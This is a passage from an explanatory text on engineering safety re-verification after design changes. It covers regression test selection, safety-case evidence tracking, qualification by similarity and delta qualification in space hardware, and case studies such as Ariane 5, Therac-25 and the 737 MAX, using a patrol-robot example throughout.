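A programmer then adds a statement just before the program returns an error, and accidentally deletes one from the step that processes a valid number. The selection algorithm goes through the old and new programs side by side from the beginning. Along each path, it stops at the first difference and selects every test that reached that point in the old program. Here it selects tests 2 and 3, and the programmer can skip test 1 because it never reaches either change. If the deletion had been the only change, test 3 would have been enough. A new check at the start of the program would have required all three tests.

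The algorithm sometimes selects a test that it could have skipped, because no efficient method can identify exactly the right tests for every program. Rothermel and Harrold constructed a program where this happens but had never found it happening in a real program.

Their proof depends on three conditions:

- The old program passed all the tests.
- The engineers have removed any test that no longer matches the specification.
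- Everything except the code stays the same, including the machine that runs it.

The robot firm does not meet the last condition. Its speed-control code may be identical, but the code now runs on a slower chip, so the engineers cannot skip its tests just because the code is unchanged.

A change can make a program fail even if every executable statement stays the same. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of a Fortran programmer who halves the precision of a variable. Their algorithm therefore selects every test that enters the part of the program containing that variable. Quantising the robot's detector is a similar change on a much larger scale. Nearly every output of a learned model depends on nearly all of its parameters, so tracing this change leads to every test that uses the detector.

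A safe selection also includes only tests that already exist. If no existing test puts a zero in the file, the algorithm can't select one that does, even if the new version handles zeros badly. Deciding what new tests a change requires is a separate problem, which Rothermel and Harrold leave aside.

NASA's guidance on regression testing, *SWE-191*, recommends an impact analysis before choosing tests, but it requires engineers to repeat all the software safety tests after any change to safety-critical code, however minor. They must also repeat them after a change to other software on the same platform. This makes sense because a system close to the limits of its memory or processor can fail after a minor change to something unrelated. If the robot gained a temperature-logging feature that ran on the same chip as the detector, engineers would have to repeat the stopping tests.

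### Finding out-of-date evidence automatically

Most safety sign-offs rely on more evidence than a test suite. Developers of some critical systems write a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests, inspections and analyses that support it. A large safety case can contain too many links for anyone to remember them all when a part changes.

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed giving each piece of evidence its own version number and a list of the inputs that produced it, with their versions. A program could then look for evidence based on old inputs. If a piece of evidence used version *v* of an input and the current version is *w*, the evidence is out of date when

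*w* > *v*

Programmers have used the same rule for decades to decide which files to rebuild after a change. The rule is useful in a safety case because engineers often update the part of the argument they are working on and forget the rest.

Jaradat and Graydon illustrate this with a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. Its software has five parts that take turns on one processor, and an analysis has shown that they cannot get stuck in an endless loop. An engineer simplifies the design by moving the tasks of one part into another, then updates the claims about what those two parts do. The analysis of endless loops doesn't mention fuel estimation, so the engineer could easily overlook it. But its listed inputs include version 1.0 of the software architecture, which is now at version 1.1, so the program marks the analysis as suspect.

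The check can also follow indirect inputs. One analysis may use a failure rate from a component's endurance test, and a second analysis may use the first one's results. If the component changes, both analyses are out of date, even though the second one's input list doesn't include the endurance test. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tried such a program when they published the idea.

The input list for the robot's 299 stops would include the camera, the detector, the chip, the brakes and the fixture or person that aligned the camera. The program would find the quantised detector if the engineers gave it a new version number. It would miss the second supplier's camera, which arrived under the old part number, unless the safety manager gave that camera its own identifier.

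#### Product lines

The robot firm may soon sell more than one version of its robot. If customers can choose any combination of ten optional features, such as a trailer hitch or a brighter lamp, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Writing a safety case for each is impractical, and so is checking all 1,024 after every change.

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, write one assurance case for the whole product line instead. They label each part of the argument with the combinations of features it applies to. When a feature changes, they can find which products' safety arguments are affected with a single analysis. They require this analysis to give the same result for each product as analysing that product separately, and they demonstrated their software tool on a line of medical devices.

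If the trailer hitch makes the robot heavier, the analysis would mark stopping distance as affected only for robots with a hitch. But someone has to record that a hitch affects stopping distance. If the engineers think of the hitch only as a way to carry boxes, the analysis will finish quickly but give wrong results for half the product line.

#### Code review

Programmers reviewing each other's code often mark a problem as resolved and never look at it again. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that "resolved" should not carry over from the version someone checked to a later one until a check confirms the fix there.

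In Alenezi's example, a reviewer complains that a function for reading order quantities accepts −3, which is invalid. The first revision only reformats the code. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, which is also invalid. The third moves the check into a helper function that correctly rejects both. A fourth revision changes the helper so that it accepts zero again. The original function doesn't change in that revision, so a reviewer who looks only there will miss the error.

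Alenezi's method records which pieces of code and settings each check used, and repeats the check when any of them changes. In an experiment with 441 problems in small Python programs, it produced the same results as repeating every check after every revision, while running 34% fewer tests. A simpler version that tracked functions but not settings missed every case in which a changed setting brought a problem back.

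Repeating a weak check after a change still missed problems. When the check consisted only of the reviewer's own example, the method wrongly reported 37% of the problems that were still present as fixed. With three examples, that fell to 11%. The experiment used artificial revision histories, so these percentages don't show how often such errors happen in real projects. The method also reduced the number of tests without saving time, because the tests were so short that the record-keeping took longer than running them all. A firm whose tests involve people walking in front of a robot wouldn't have that problem.

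### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it was no longer useful. Engineers had added the extra time more than ten years earlier so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the extra time, but the project kept it to stay consistent with Ariane 4, presumably because people were reluctant to change software that worked.

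Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The software treated this as a hardware failure and shut down the unit it was running on. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist.

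The inertial reference system had passed rigorous tests of the physical environment, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 required. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the system's specification, and no test used that trajectory. They missed the first step of the analysis because they described the old system as unchanged without describing what had changed around it.

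The project team could have caught this fault during software design or in a simulation of the whole flight. While designing the software, engineers identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against any trajectory data. The team had planned to include the real inertial reference system in the simulation, but in 1992 decided to use a software model instead. Including the real system could have exposed the fault.

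The board considered the reasons for that decision technically valid. For example, the simulator couldn't produce signals precise enough to test navigation accuracy with the real unit. But the decision was also based on the assumption that the unit's own tests and its record on Ariane 4 were enough, and neither had involved the new trajectory.

The board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in their software about the values it will receive, and compare those assumptions with the limits of the equipment. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. If the navigation unit's documents had stated the largest horizontal velocity it could handle, an engineer could have compared that figure with Ariane 5's planned velocity.

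### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that AECL had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

Hospitals had used the designs behind those machines without computers before AECL added software, mainly for convenience. The Therac-20 still had separate circuits to monitor its electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and did not duplicate all of this protection.

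The Therac-20 had related software faults, but its interlocks kept them from injuring anyone, and nobody recognised the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. The older machine's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and AECL could not apply it to the software alone. AECL missed the fourth step, marking the evidence that had depended on the interlocks it removed.

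AECL analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983 using a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It also put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

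The same manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20, so he had no reason to check what the older machine's interlocks had been doing. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* calls it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has been used extensively. Past use is evidence of safety only if the protection around the software is the same.

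AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Decades later, Leveson looked back at the accidents in *The Therac-25* and warned that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. When that software is changed, an engineer should ask whether the change can disable both the machine's normal controls and its protection.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which could make the nose rise too far in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* describes how a faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

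After an early safety assessment, Boeing allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser much further, although the function's purpose stayed the same. Pilots could easily correct a false activation that moved the stabiliser slightly, but a larger movement might be dangerous. The engineers therefore needed to return to the hazard list and reconsider everything that depended on the original limit, including their assumptions about how pilots would react.

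This reassessment was incomplete. The House Transportation Committee (2020) cited a finding by American accident investigators that Boeing never fully assessed how a false MCAS activation would appear to pilots. Information about MCAS was also disjointed, both within Boeing and in what it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. According to AirlineGeeks, internal messages showed that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA and presented the function as a modification of an existing system. Without being told of those changes, FAA evaluators could hardly trace their effects.

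The change also made other weaknesses worse. The FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft listed three related safety issues: MCAS relied on a single sensor, could reset and issue its command repeatedly, and had too much authority over the stabiliser. One false reading or extra command might do little harm if the stabiliser moves only slightly, but each repetition of a large movement takes the aircraft much further from level flight. An engineer who considered only the new limit, and assumed one activation from a working sensor, would have underestimated the danger.

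### What a trace can miss

Engineers can trace a design change only through the connections they know about. The robot firm had no drawing that linked the camera's infrared filter to the detection of people at night, so even a careful trace from the filter would have stopped at picture quality. The safety manager found the connection by running the old and new cameras side by side.

This is a good reason to run some tests of the whole system even when the trace shows no tests that need repeating. A few dozen approaches by day and night would cost the robot firm little compared with the full programme. They would be too few to show that the failure rate is below 1%, but they might reveal a large effect that nobody expected.

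Engineers can also look for reasons why their conclusion might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, call these reasons *defeaters*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose a supplier claims that the new camera doesn't affect detection. The fact that the robot detected 27 fewer people in time would be a rebutting defeater. If the supplier then cited a daytime trial that showed no problem, the lack of night testing would be an undercutting defeater.

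Changes in operating conditions are easy to miss because most firms start an impact analysis when an engineer asks to change a part. If a customer moves a robot from a dry warehouse to a cold store with a wet floor, the stopping distances may be wrong, but no engineer has asked for a change, and the first person at the firm to know about the move is probably in sales. The firm therefore has to list the operating conditions in the baseline and tell sales and site staff to report any change in those conditions, just as an engineer would report a new part.

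### Many small changes

A firm can also analyse every change correctly and still end up with an unsafe product. Suppose the robot firm decides that an update needs a new stopping test only if it delays braking by more than 50 milliseconds, which is ten centimetres of travel at two metres per second. Over two years the engineers release ten updates, each of which adds 20 milliseconds. Because they compare each update only with the one before, none needs a test. After the tenth, the robot travels 40 centimetres further before it brakes than the prototype did in its stopping test, which nobody has repeated.

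The engineers address this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested baseline instead of the previous version, so that small delays add up. The first two updates are then 20 and 40 milliseconds slower than the baseline, and the third is 60 milliseconds slower, which triggers the test even though the limit hasn't changed.

Alenezi's code-review method compares each new revision with the one on which a check last ran, however many revisions ago that was. When the method repeats the check, the new revision becomes the reference for the next comparison.

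The robot firm needs to be careful about moving its baseline in this way. If the engineers repeat only the stopping test, they have a new baseline for stopping distance, but they still have to compare night-time detection with the prototype's. Otherwise, a series of partial tests could replace the whole baseline without anyone testing the complete robot.

Comparing with the baseline also makes it easier to see when changes combine badly. A slower chip might be acceptable at the prototype's speed, and a slightly faster motor might be acceptable with the prototype's chip, but together they could make the robot stop too late. If the chip was changed in an earlier version, a comparison with the previous version would show only the motor change, while a comparison with the baseline would show both.

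That list gets harder to analyse as it grows. Ten changes make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, not counting combinations of three or more. At some point it is cheaper to retest the whole robot and start a new baseline than to keep analysing the list.

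## Accepting changed hardware by similarity or by partial re-test

Once engineers have traced a change, they can qualify the changed item in one of three ways. In *qualification by similarity*, they show that its differences from a tested item don't matter and accept it without a new qualification test. In *delta qualification*, they test only the requirements that the change or a new use could affect. In a *full qualification*, they test the item as if it were a new design.

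Space engineers have written detailed criteria for this choice. They often reuse equipment from earlier missions, and they can rarely repair it after launch.

### What similarity requires

Welch (2010), in *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines*, sets out the criteria used here. He wrote the guide at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the American military on space systems, with contributors from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other companies. A similarity argument involves a candidate, which needs qualification, and a reference unit, which already has it. The reference unit must meet four conditions:

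- It passed its own qualification tests, and did not itself qualify by similarity.
- It was representative of the units that fly, or it has flown.
- It still worked properly after the environmental tests, and nobody had to waive a performance requirement.
- Its drawings, specifications, test procedures, test reports and failure reports are still available.

Engineers then compare the two units in five areas: function, environment, design, manufacturing and testing. In each area, the reference unit's record has to cover what the candidate will face. For example, the record covers the candidate for vibration if the reference unit survived vibration at least as strong and as long as the candidate's qualification test would require.

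Design is the hardest area to judge. Welch generally allows parts and materials to be replaced with equally reliable ones already on the programme's approved list. Adding or removing parts usually rules out similarity, particularly for moving parts, glass or ceramic parts, crystals, magnetic devices or equipment that converts power. The manufacturing conditions are even stricter. The same manufacturer must have made both units in the same facility, with identical tools and processes.

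Few units qualify entirely by similarity, because parts go out of production, factories move and missions differ. Those that do must still pass the same acceptance tests as every other unit.

Specialists have to judge whether a difference is small enough, and Welch doesn't claim that a formula can replace their judgement. He wants them to write down their reasons and defend them before a review board independent of the organisation making the unit. This scrutiny matters because the people proposing acceptance by similarity would usually have to pay for the test.

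Shipbuilders use a simpler version of the procedure. Bath Iron Works' *Vibration Type 1 Qualification Specification 073-04* (2019), which covers equipment on the US Navy's DDG 51 destroyers, has a decision tree that leads to either an application to extend an earlier vibration qualification or a new test. Its similarity checklist refers to an item "previously qualified by testing".

### When a qualified item needs another test

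An item can also change after it has qualified. Welch gives separate guidance for redesign, manufacturing changes, new environments and repairs.

After a redesign, engineers ask whether the change could in any way affect the confidence they gained from the original qualification. They also consider how critical the item is and whether it has a backup.

A minor change to a simple *manufacturing* step generally needs no requalification. Moving the factory does, even if nobody has deliberately changed the process, because much can depend on undocumented details, as Fogbank showed.

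Engineers normally qualify an item at a level above the one they predict in service, and the difference is the qualification margin. If they later predict a harsher environment that leaves less than half of the original margin, they should requalify the item, though perhaps only for the environment that changed.

This rule is more lenient than the one for similarity. Suppose a unit was qualified with a margin of 6 decibels and the predicted vibration then rises by 2 decibels. The unit can keep its qualification because it still has 4 decibels of margin. But the old test can't be used to qualify a new candidate that needs the full 6 decibels above the new prediction, because the test was 2 decibels too weak.

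With a repair, the work needed to reach the faulty part can matter more than the part itself. If a technician swaps one plug-in module for another that has been through equally demanding tests, a functional test may be enough. Soldering or welding can damage nearby parts. Most of the unit's earlier tests are probably invalid if the technician has to take much of it apart, however simple the repair, or if inspectors can't examine the repair as closely as they examined the original work.

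Besides costing money, each vibration test uses up some of a unit's fatigue life, so Welch tells engineers to count the time a unit has already spent under test before they plan more tests.

### Heritage categories and the American standard

European space projects sort products into categories by their *heritage*, meaning their history of earlier qualification. The categories come from ECSS's *Space engineering Verification* (2018), a standard that the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry maintain together.

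| Category | Product | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unmodified, from the same maker using the same tools and processes, and already tested at least as severely as the new project requires | None |
| B | Unmodified, but its earlier tests were less severe or different | Delta, decided case by case |
| C | Modified | Delta or full, including testing, depending on the effect of the modification |
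| D | Newly designed | Full |

Category C is broad because a modification can be a change to the design, parts, materials, tools, processes or procedures, or just a new supplier or manufacturer. ECSS allows qualification by similarity only for category A products and for category B products that turn out to need no testing. Like Welch, it does not accept a reference product that was itself qualified by similarity.

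The European rule is stricter about small substitutions. If a unit used an equally reliable resistor from another supplier, an American review board could accept the unit by similarity, while the European standard would put it in category C and require some testing. The rules differ less on larger changes. For example, a move to a new factory would rule out acceptance by similarity under both.

ECSS classes similarity as a form of analysis and says tests generally give more confidence. A project that verifies a requirement by analysis alone must assess the requirement's impact on the mission and, if that impact would be major, plan how to reduce the risk.

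The main American military standard for ground tests of rockets, spacecraft and the units inside them is the U.S. Air Force's SMC-S-016, *Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage and Space Vehicles* (2014). *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles* (Welch and McCarthy, 2020) added an option to shorten some tests of electronic units with a long and reliable record. Under this option, a unit's acceptance test can include as few as 10 thermal cycles, at least three of them in a vacuum.

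The manufacturer has to show that the units in the record were built in the same facility, with the same tools and equally trained staff, and without a break that affected the continuity of production. The failure rate must not be rising. The record also has to include failures in later tests of the larger assembly and in flight, because a unit with a hidden defect might pass its own tests.

Welch and McCarthy allow no such reduction in qualification testing. They reason that if a change is large enough to require requalification, the earlier units no longer count as heritage for the new one. A good production record can therefore justify less checking of each new copy, but it can't replace tests of a redesigned unit.

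Some qualifications also expire. Under a draft of the European Space Agency's *Requirements for Qualification of Standard Electronic Components for Space Application* (2013), a component's qualification lasts at most two years at a time, and only if the manufacturer keeps strictly to the approved process. An extension requires recent production and test data. If the qualification lapses, components made during the gap count as unqualified, even if they have not changed.

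### Choosing between the three

The table below combines the American and European criteria. Choosing between delta and full qualification is partly a matter of judgement, and a project following the European standard would move some entries from the second column to the third.

| What has changed | Similarity, or no new test | Delta qualification | Full qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or parts | Substitutes are equally reliable, and the tested unit covers the new one in every respect | The change could affect requirements that engineers can list | The design is new, or nobody can say where the effects stop |
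| Manufacturing | A small change to a simple step | A new process, supplier or factory, with the same design | So much is new that the old test articles no longer represent the product |
| Environment | At least half the original margin remains | Less than half remains, in one or a few environments | Most environments are harsher, or the use is entirely different |
| Repair | The part unplugs, and its replacement has passed equally demanding tests | Soldering, different tools or poor access for inspection put certain tests in doubt | The repair changed the design enough to count as a new one |
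| Reference unit | It passed its own tests, and the records survive | It passed, but under conditions that only partly cover the new use | No tested reference exists, or its records are missing |

If several rows apply, the row that demands the most testing decides.

### A new connector and stronger vibration

Suppose a company has a qualified electronics box that flew on one rocket and will now fly on another that shakes harder. The connector that joins the box to its cables is no longer made. The replacement fits the same hole but seals its pins in glass instead of plastic.

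The company originally tested the box at twice the predicted acceleration, which is 6 decibels above the prediction on a logarithmic scale. The prediction for the new rocket is 4 decibels higher than for the old one, so the earlier test exceeds it by only 2 decibels. That is less than half of the original margin, and the box needs a new vibration test. To restore the full margin, the engineers have to test at about 3.2 times the acceleration predicted for the old rocket.

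The whole box can't be qualified by similarity because the connector has glass parts, which are on Welch's list of troublesome additions. But most of the box is unchanged, so a delta qualification is enough.

| Earlier test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Stands | The chips, housing and orbit are the same |
| Vibration | Repeat at the higher level | Too little margin remains, and the connector is new |
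| Shock | Repeat at the old level | The predicted shock is the same, but glass seals can crack |
| Thermal cycling | Repeat on a sample board with the new connector | Glass, metal and solder expand by different amounts |
| Electromagnetic interference | Repeat the tests that involve the cables | The connector is part of the cable's shielding |
| Function | Repeat before and after each of the other tests | A test shows little if nobody checks that the box still works |

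Engineers can be too quick to rely on the earlier electromagnetic tests when a replacement part fits without any other change. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, a trade magazine for electronics engineers, accepting such a part by similarity may be reasonable if the circuit board and filter components stay the same. The magazine still advises engineers to ask whether the part runs at a different clock speed or produces different harmonics (unwanted signals at multiples of a frequency). Even a plain connector, which has no clock, may ground the cable's shield less well than the one it replaces.

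A newly built box with the new connector is the better choice for the vibration test. The original qualification box is probably still available and would be cheaper to use, but it has the old connector, so a pass would not show whether the new connector can withstand the new vibration level. The original box has also lost some of its fatigue life. The engineers monitor the new box's signals while it shakes, because a loose contact may work perfectly once the shaking stops.

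If the company can't afford an extra box for testing, it can test the first flight box at a reduced level or for a shorter time. This demonstrates less margin and uses up part of the life of a box that the mission needs.

### Nuclear warheads

A company can always run a vibration test if its similarity argument turns out to be weak. The American weapons laboratories have had no such option for nuclear warheads since September 1992, when the United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test before a moratorium. Warheads age, and engineers replace parts of them. The laboratories can test the replacement parts and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but they have to use computer models and the records of more than 1,000 past tests to infer how the complete warhead would perform.

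They often express the result as a ratio of margin to uncertainty:

confidence ratio = *M* / *U*

*M* is the margin, the difference between the expected performance and the minimum the warhead needs to work. *U* is the uncertainty about both figures. A ratio *M*/*U* well above 1 means the warhead should still work even if the estimates are wrong by as much as the scientists think plausible.

Suppose, in invented units, that a stage of the warhead must release at least 100 units of energy and that scientists expect 130, with an uncertainty of 15. The margin is 30, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. The laboratory then replaces a component. The expected energy falls only to 127, but the scientists know less about the new component, so the uncertainty rises to 25. The ratio drops to 27/25, or about 1.1, which makes the case for certification much weaker even though the expected energy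 has hardly changed.

The ratio is useful because it shows that a weak case can be repaired by increasing the margin or reducing the uncertainty. But it isn't a probability, and two teams with the same data can get different ratios if they estimate *U* differently. *U* also leaves out effects that nobody has thought of, and a full test is most valuable for finding those.

#### The dispute over remanufacture

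In the 1980s, when the United States was still testing nuclear weapons, scientists disagreed about whether it could keep its warheads reliable under a test ban by making new copies of old designs. In a 1987 report to Congress, George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that it could not count on this. They considered exact copies unrealistic because materials go out of production, suppliers change their processes and experienced workers retire. They also noted that about a third of modern warhead designs had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems.

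Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, drew the opposite conclusion in his own report that year. He argued that many of those problems involved designs that had entered the stockpile without adequate testing, so they were poor evidence about well-tested designs. He thought well-tested designs were robust enough that the country could remanufacture them without new nuclear tests if manufacturers stayed close to the original specifications.

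The disagreement is partly about which earlier warheads to count. The failure rate is an alarming one in three if every design counts, and lower if only thoroughly tested designs do, though that leaves fewer cases to learn from. Kidder was in effect applying the space engineers' rule that a reference unit must have passed its own tests. Miller and his colleagues had the stronger argument about copies, as Fogbank later showed. But the Fogbank team found what its copy lacked without a nuclear test, so it remains unsettled whether such a test is ever the only way to do so.

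In 2009 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, reviewed programmes to extend the lives of warheads. According to its public summary, JASON found no evidence that the accumulated changes from ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification. It concluded that similar methods could extend the warheads' lives for decades with no expected loss of confidence, but warned that the programme for inspecting stockpiled warheads was becoming inadequate.

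JASON's conclusion favours Kidder's position but doesn't prove him right about remanufacture in general, because the refurbishments up to then had largely kept the original plutonium cores. A warhead with a newly made core differs more from the tested one, so its certification needs a separate argument.

The American moratorium on nuclear testing has never been backed by a ratified treaty. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. The two statements left it unclear, going into 2026, whether the moratorium would continue.

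### How similarity arguments succeed and fail

A good similarity argument, whether for a warhead or a connector, requires that the engineers know how the item could fail, that they have measured the difference that bears on that failure, and that enough margin remains after they allow for the difference.

Suppose a supplier makes a bracket from a slightly weaker alloy. The bracket fails by bending, so the engineers measure the new alloy's strength and find it 5% lower. The old bracket held three times the load it carries in service, so the new one should hold about 2.85 times that load. A new load test would add little, because the engineers already know how the bracket fails, how much weaker the new alloy is, and how much margin remains.

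If the bracket could also fail by corrosion, the same measurement would be irrelevant to that failure. Engineers tend to measure whatever is easy, such as weight, size or strength, and then write that the items are similar. They need to state which failure each comparison addresses.

Similarity arguments also go wrong when they are chained. For example, a pump might pass its tests in a heated building. The manufacturer then accepts a second model for an unheated shed because it has the same motor, and a third for a ship's deck because it has the same housing as the second. Nobody has tested any of the three in salt spray, and the third may share very little with the first, even though each step sounds reasonable. This is why Welch and ECSS both refuse to use an item as the reference if it was itself qualified by similarity.

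Comparing every model directly with the tested one avoids a chain of comparisons, but it doesn't help if the original test didn't cover the present use. Even if all three pumps were identical, the test in a heated building would not show whether they could withstand salt spray.

### The robot's camera

Under the European categories, the second supplier's camera puts the patrol robot in category C, because both the supplier and the parts have changed. The camera also fails Welch's criteria, because a different manufacturer makes it with a different sensor and lens. The purchasing department can't have it accepted by similarity under either set of rules.

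The new camera also has no margin against the sign-off's limit of 1% failed approaches. In the side-by-side trial at night, the detector failed in about 7% of approaches with this camera. Even if the robot never failed by day, it could meet the limit only if fewer than about 14% of approaches happened at night.

Suppose the supplier offers a leakier infrared filter. The firm now knows how the failure happens, so it can measure how much near-infrared light the filter lets through. The engineers try a series of filters and find that the detector begins to miss people when less than 5% gets through. The new filter lets through 8% on average, a margin of 3 percentage points. Individual filters vary by up to 1 point, and the engineers know the 5% threshold only to within another point. Adding the two gives an uncertainty of 2 points, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.5.

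That is a reasonable start, but it depends on what the engineers tried. If everyone in the trials wore the same overalls, the threshold for other clothing could be higher, and the real uncertainty would be larger than 2. The ratio also covers only the filter, not the camera's other differences.

The firm should therefore run a delta qualification. The bench test of the brakes remains valid. The engineers fit the new filter and repeat the tests they marked when they traced the camera's differences. If the camera passes, it becomes a tested reference, and the firm can compare a third supplier's camera with it directly.

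## Judging a successor that is larger, more numerous or used for longer

A delta qualification may clear the new camera, but the firm tested only one robot, briefly, and is about to put 1,000 to work for years. A bigger model may follow. To judge these successors, the safety manager has to *extrapolate*, or use results from the tested range to predict what will happen outside it.

### A ship tested at 1:25

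Shipbuilders need to know how much engine power a ship requires before they build it, so they tow a small model through a long tank of water and measure its drag. Most of the drag comes from making waves and from water rubbing against the hull. Engineers describe these effects with two numbers:

Froude number = *V* / √(*gL*)

Reynolds number = *VL* / *ν*

Here *V* is the speed, *L* is the length of the hull, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ν* is the viscosity of the water. The Froude number, which governs the waves, compares inertia with gravity. The Reynolds number, which governs friction, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. If the model matched the ship in both numbers, its drag would scale directly to the ship's. But a scaled hull can't match both, as Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik explain in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics* (2022).

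A 1:25 scale model makes the right waves at one fifth of the ship's speed, because √25 is 5. A model of a 20-knot ship therefore travels at 4 knots. It is 25 times shorter and 5 times slower than the ship, so its Reynolds number is 125 times too low. To match the Reynolds number in the same water, engineers would have to tow the model at 500 knots, and the waves would then be wrong. So they match the waves and correct the friction by calculation.

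Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* worked through an example at exactly this scale in 1907, for a 500-foot ship and a 20-foot model:

1. The engineers tow the model at 4 knots and measure its total drag.
2. They calculate the friction on a flat surface of the same length and area, and subtract it. This leaves 7.73 pounds, which comes mainly from waves.
3. They multiply the remainder by 25³, or 15,625, to get about 120,800 pounds for the ship at 20 knots. Salt water is denser than the fresh water in the tank, which raises the figure to 123,900 pounds.
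4. They calculate the friction on the full-size hull and add it.

They can't simply multiply the model's whole drag by 15,625, because friction is relatively stronger on a small hull. A formula that the world's towing tanks adopted in 1957 gives the friction coefficient as

*C* = 0.075 / (log₁₀ *Re* − 2)²

where *Re* is the Reynolds number. For a model with a Reynolds number of 10 million, the coefficient is 0.0030. For the ship, at 1.25 billion, it is about 0.0015. Skipping the correction would therefore double the estimate of the ship's friction.

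A sign-off on the ship's power therefore depends on both the test and the formula, which is itself an extrapolation. In 1907 the friction figures came from small, smooth planks towed at low speeds, while real hulls were far longer and rougher. The towing tanks adopted the 1957 formula as an interim solution, and the standard method still uses it, according to *Assessment of Experimental, Computational, and Combined EFD/CFD Methods for Ship Performance Prediction* (Korkmaz, 2023).

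That method, which dates from 1978, also multiplies the friction of a flat plate by a *form factor* to allow for the hull's curved shape. It assumes that the form factor is the same for the model and the ship, but Terziev and colleagues cite abundant evidence that it changes with the Reynolds number. In Korkmaz's simulations, the form factor was about 9% lower for a model tanker than for the full-size ship, and about 6% lower for a model container ship than for the full-size one. Engineers can get thousands of different power predictions for the same hull, depending on the method they choose for each component of drag.

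Shipbuilders can still use these predictions because they have checked them against real ships. The 1978 method grew out of a comparison with about 1,000 sea trials. Korkmaz compared its predictions with 60 more trials, on 14 cargo ships, and found that 95% of the measured powers were within 11% of the prediction after a correction for systematic bias. Some of that error came from the trials themselves, because sister ships carrying the same load differed by up to 18% in measured power.

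The method is routine today. SSPA, a Swedish towing-tank company, used it with a 1:24.375 scale model to predict the power of the National Security Multi-Mission Vessel, an American government ship. The test file should identify the friction formula, the form factor and any correction from past trials, because changing any of these changes the predicted power even if the model stays the same. The model test justifies building the ship, but the finished ship is accepted only after its own speed trial, and the shipyard pays a penalty if it misses the contract speed.

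The robot firm would have a similar problem with a bigger robot. If it doubled every dimension of every part and kept the same materials, the robot would weigh eight times as much, but its brake pads would have only four times the area. When the robot stopped from the same speed, each square centimetre of pad would have to absorb twice as much energy. The larger robot's brakes might therefore overheat even if the prototype's never did.

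### A thousand robots

The prototype's 299 clean stops ruled out only failure rates above about 1% per approach, so a large fleet of identical robots could still fail often. If each robot meets 20 people a day, a thousand robots could fail up to about 200 times a day (1,000 × 20 × 0.01). The true rate may be far lower, but 299 stops are too few to show that.

If the firm wanted no more than one failure a year on average across the whole fleet, the failure rate would have to be at most about one in 7.3 million approaches. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take millions of trials in which a person walks in front of a robot, not a few hundred more.

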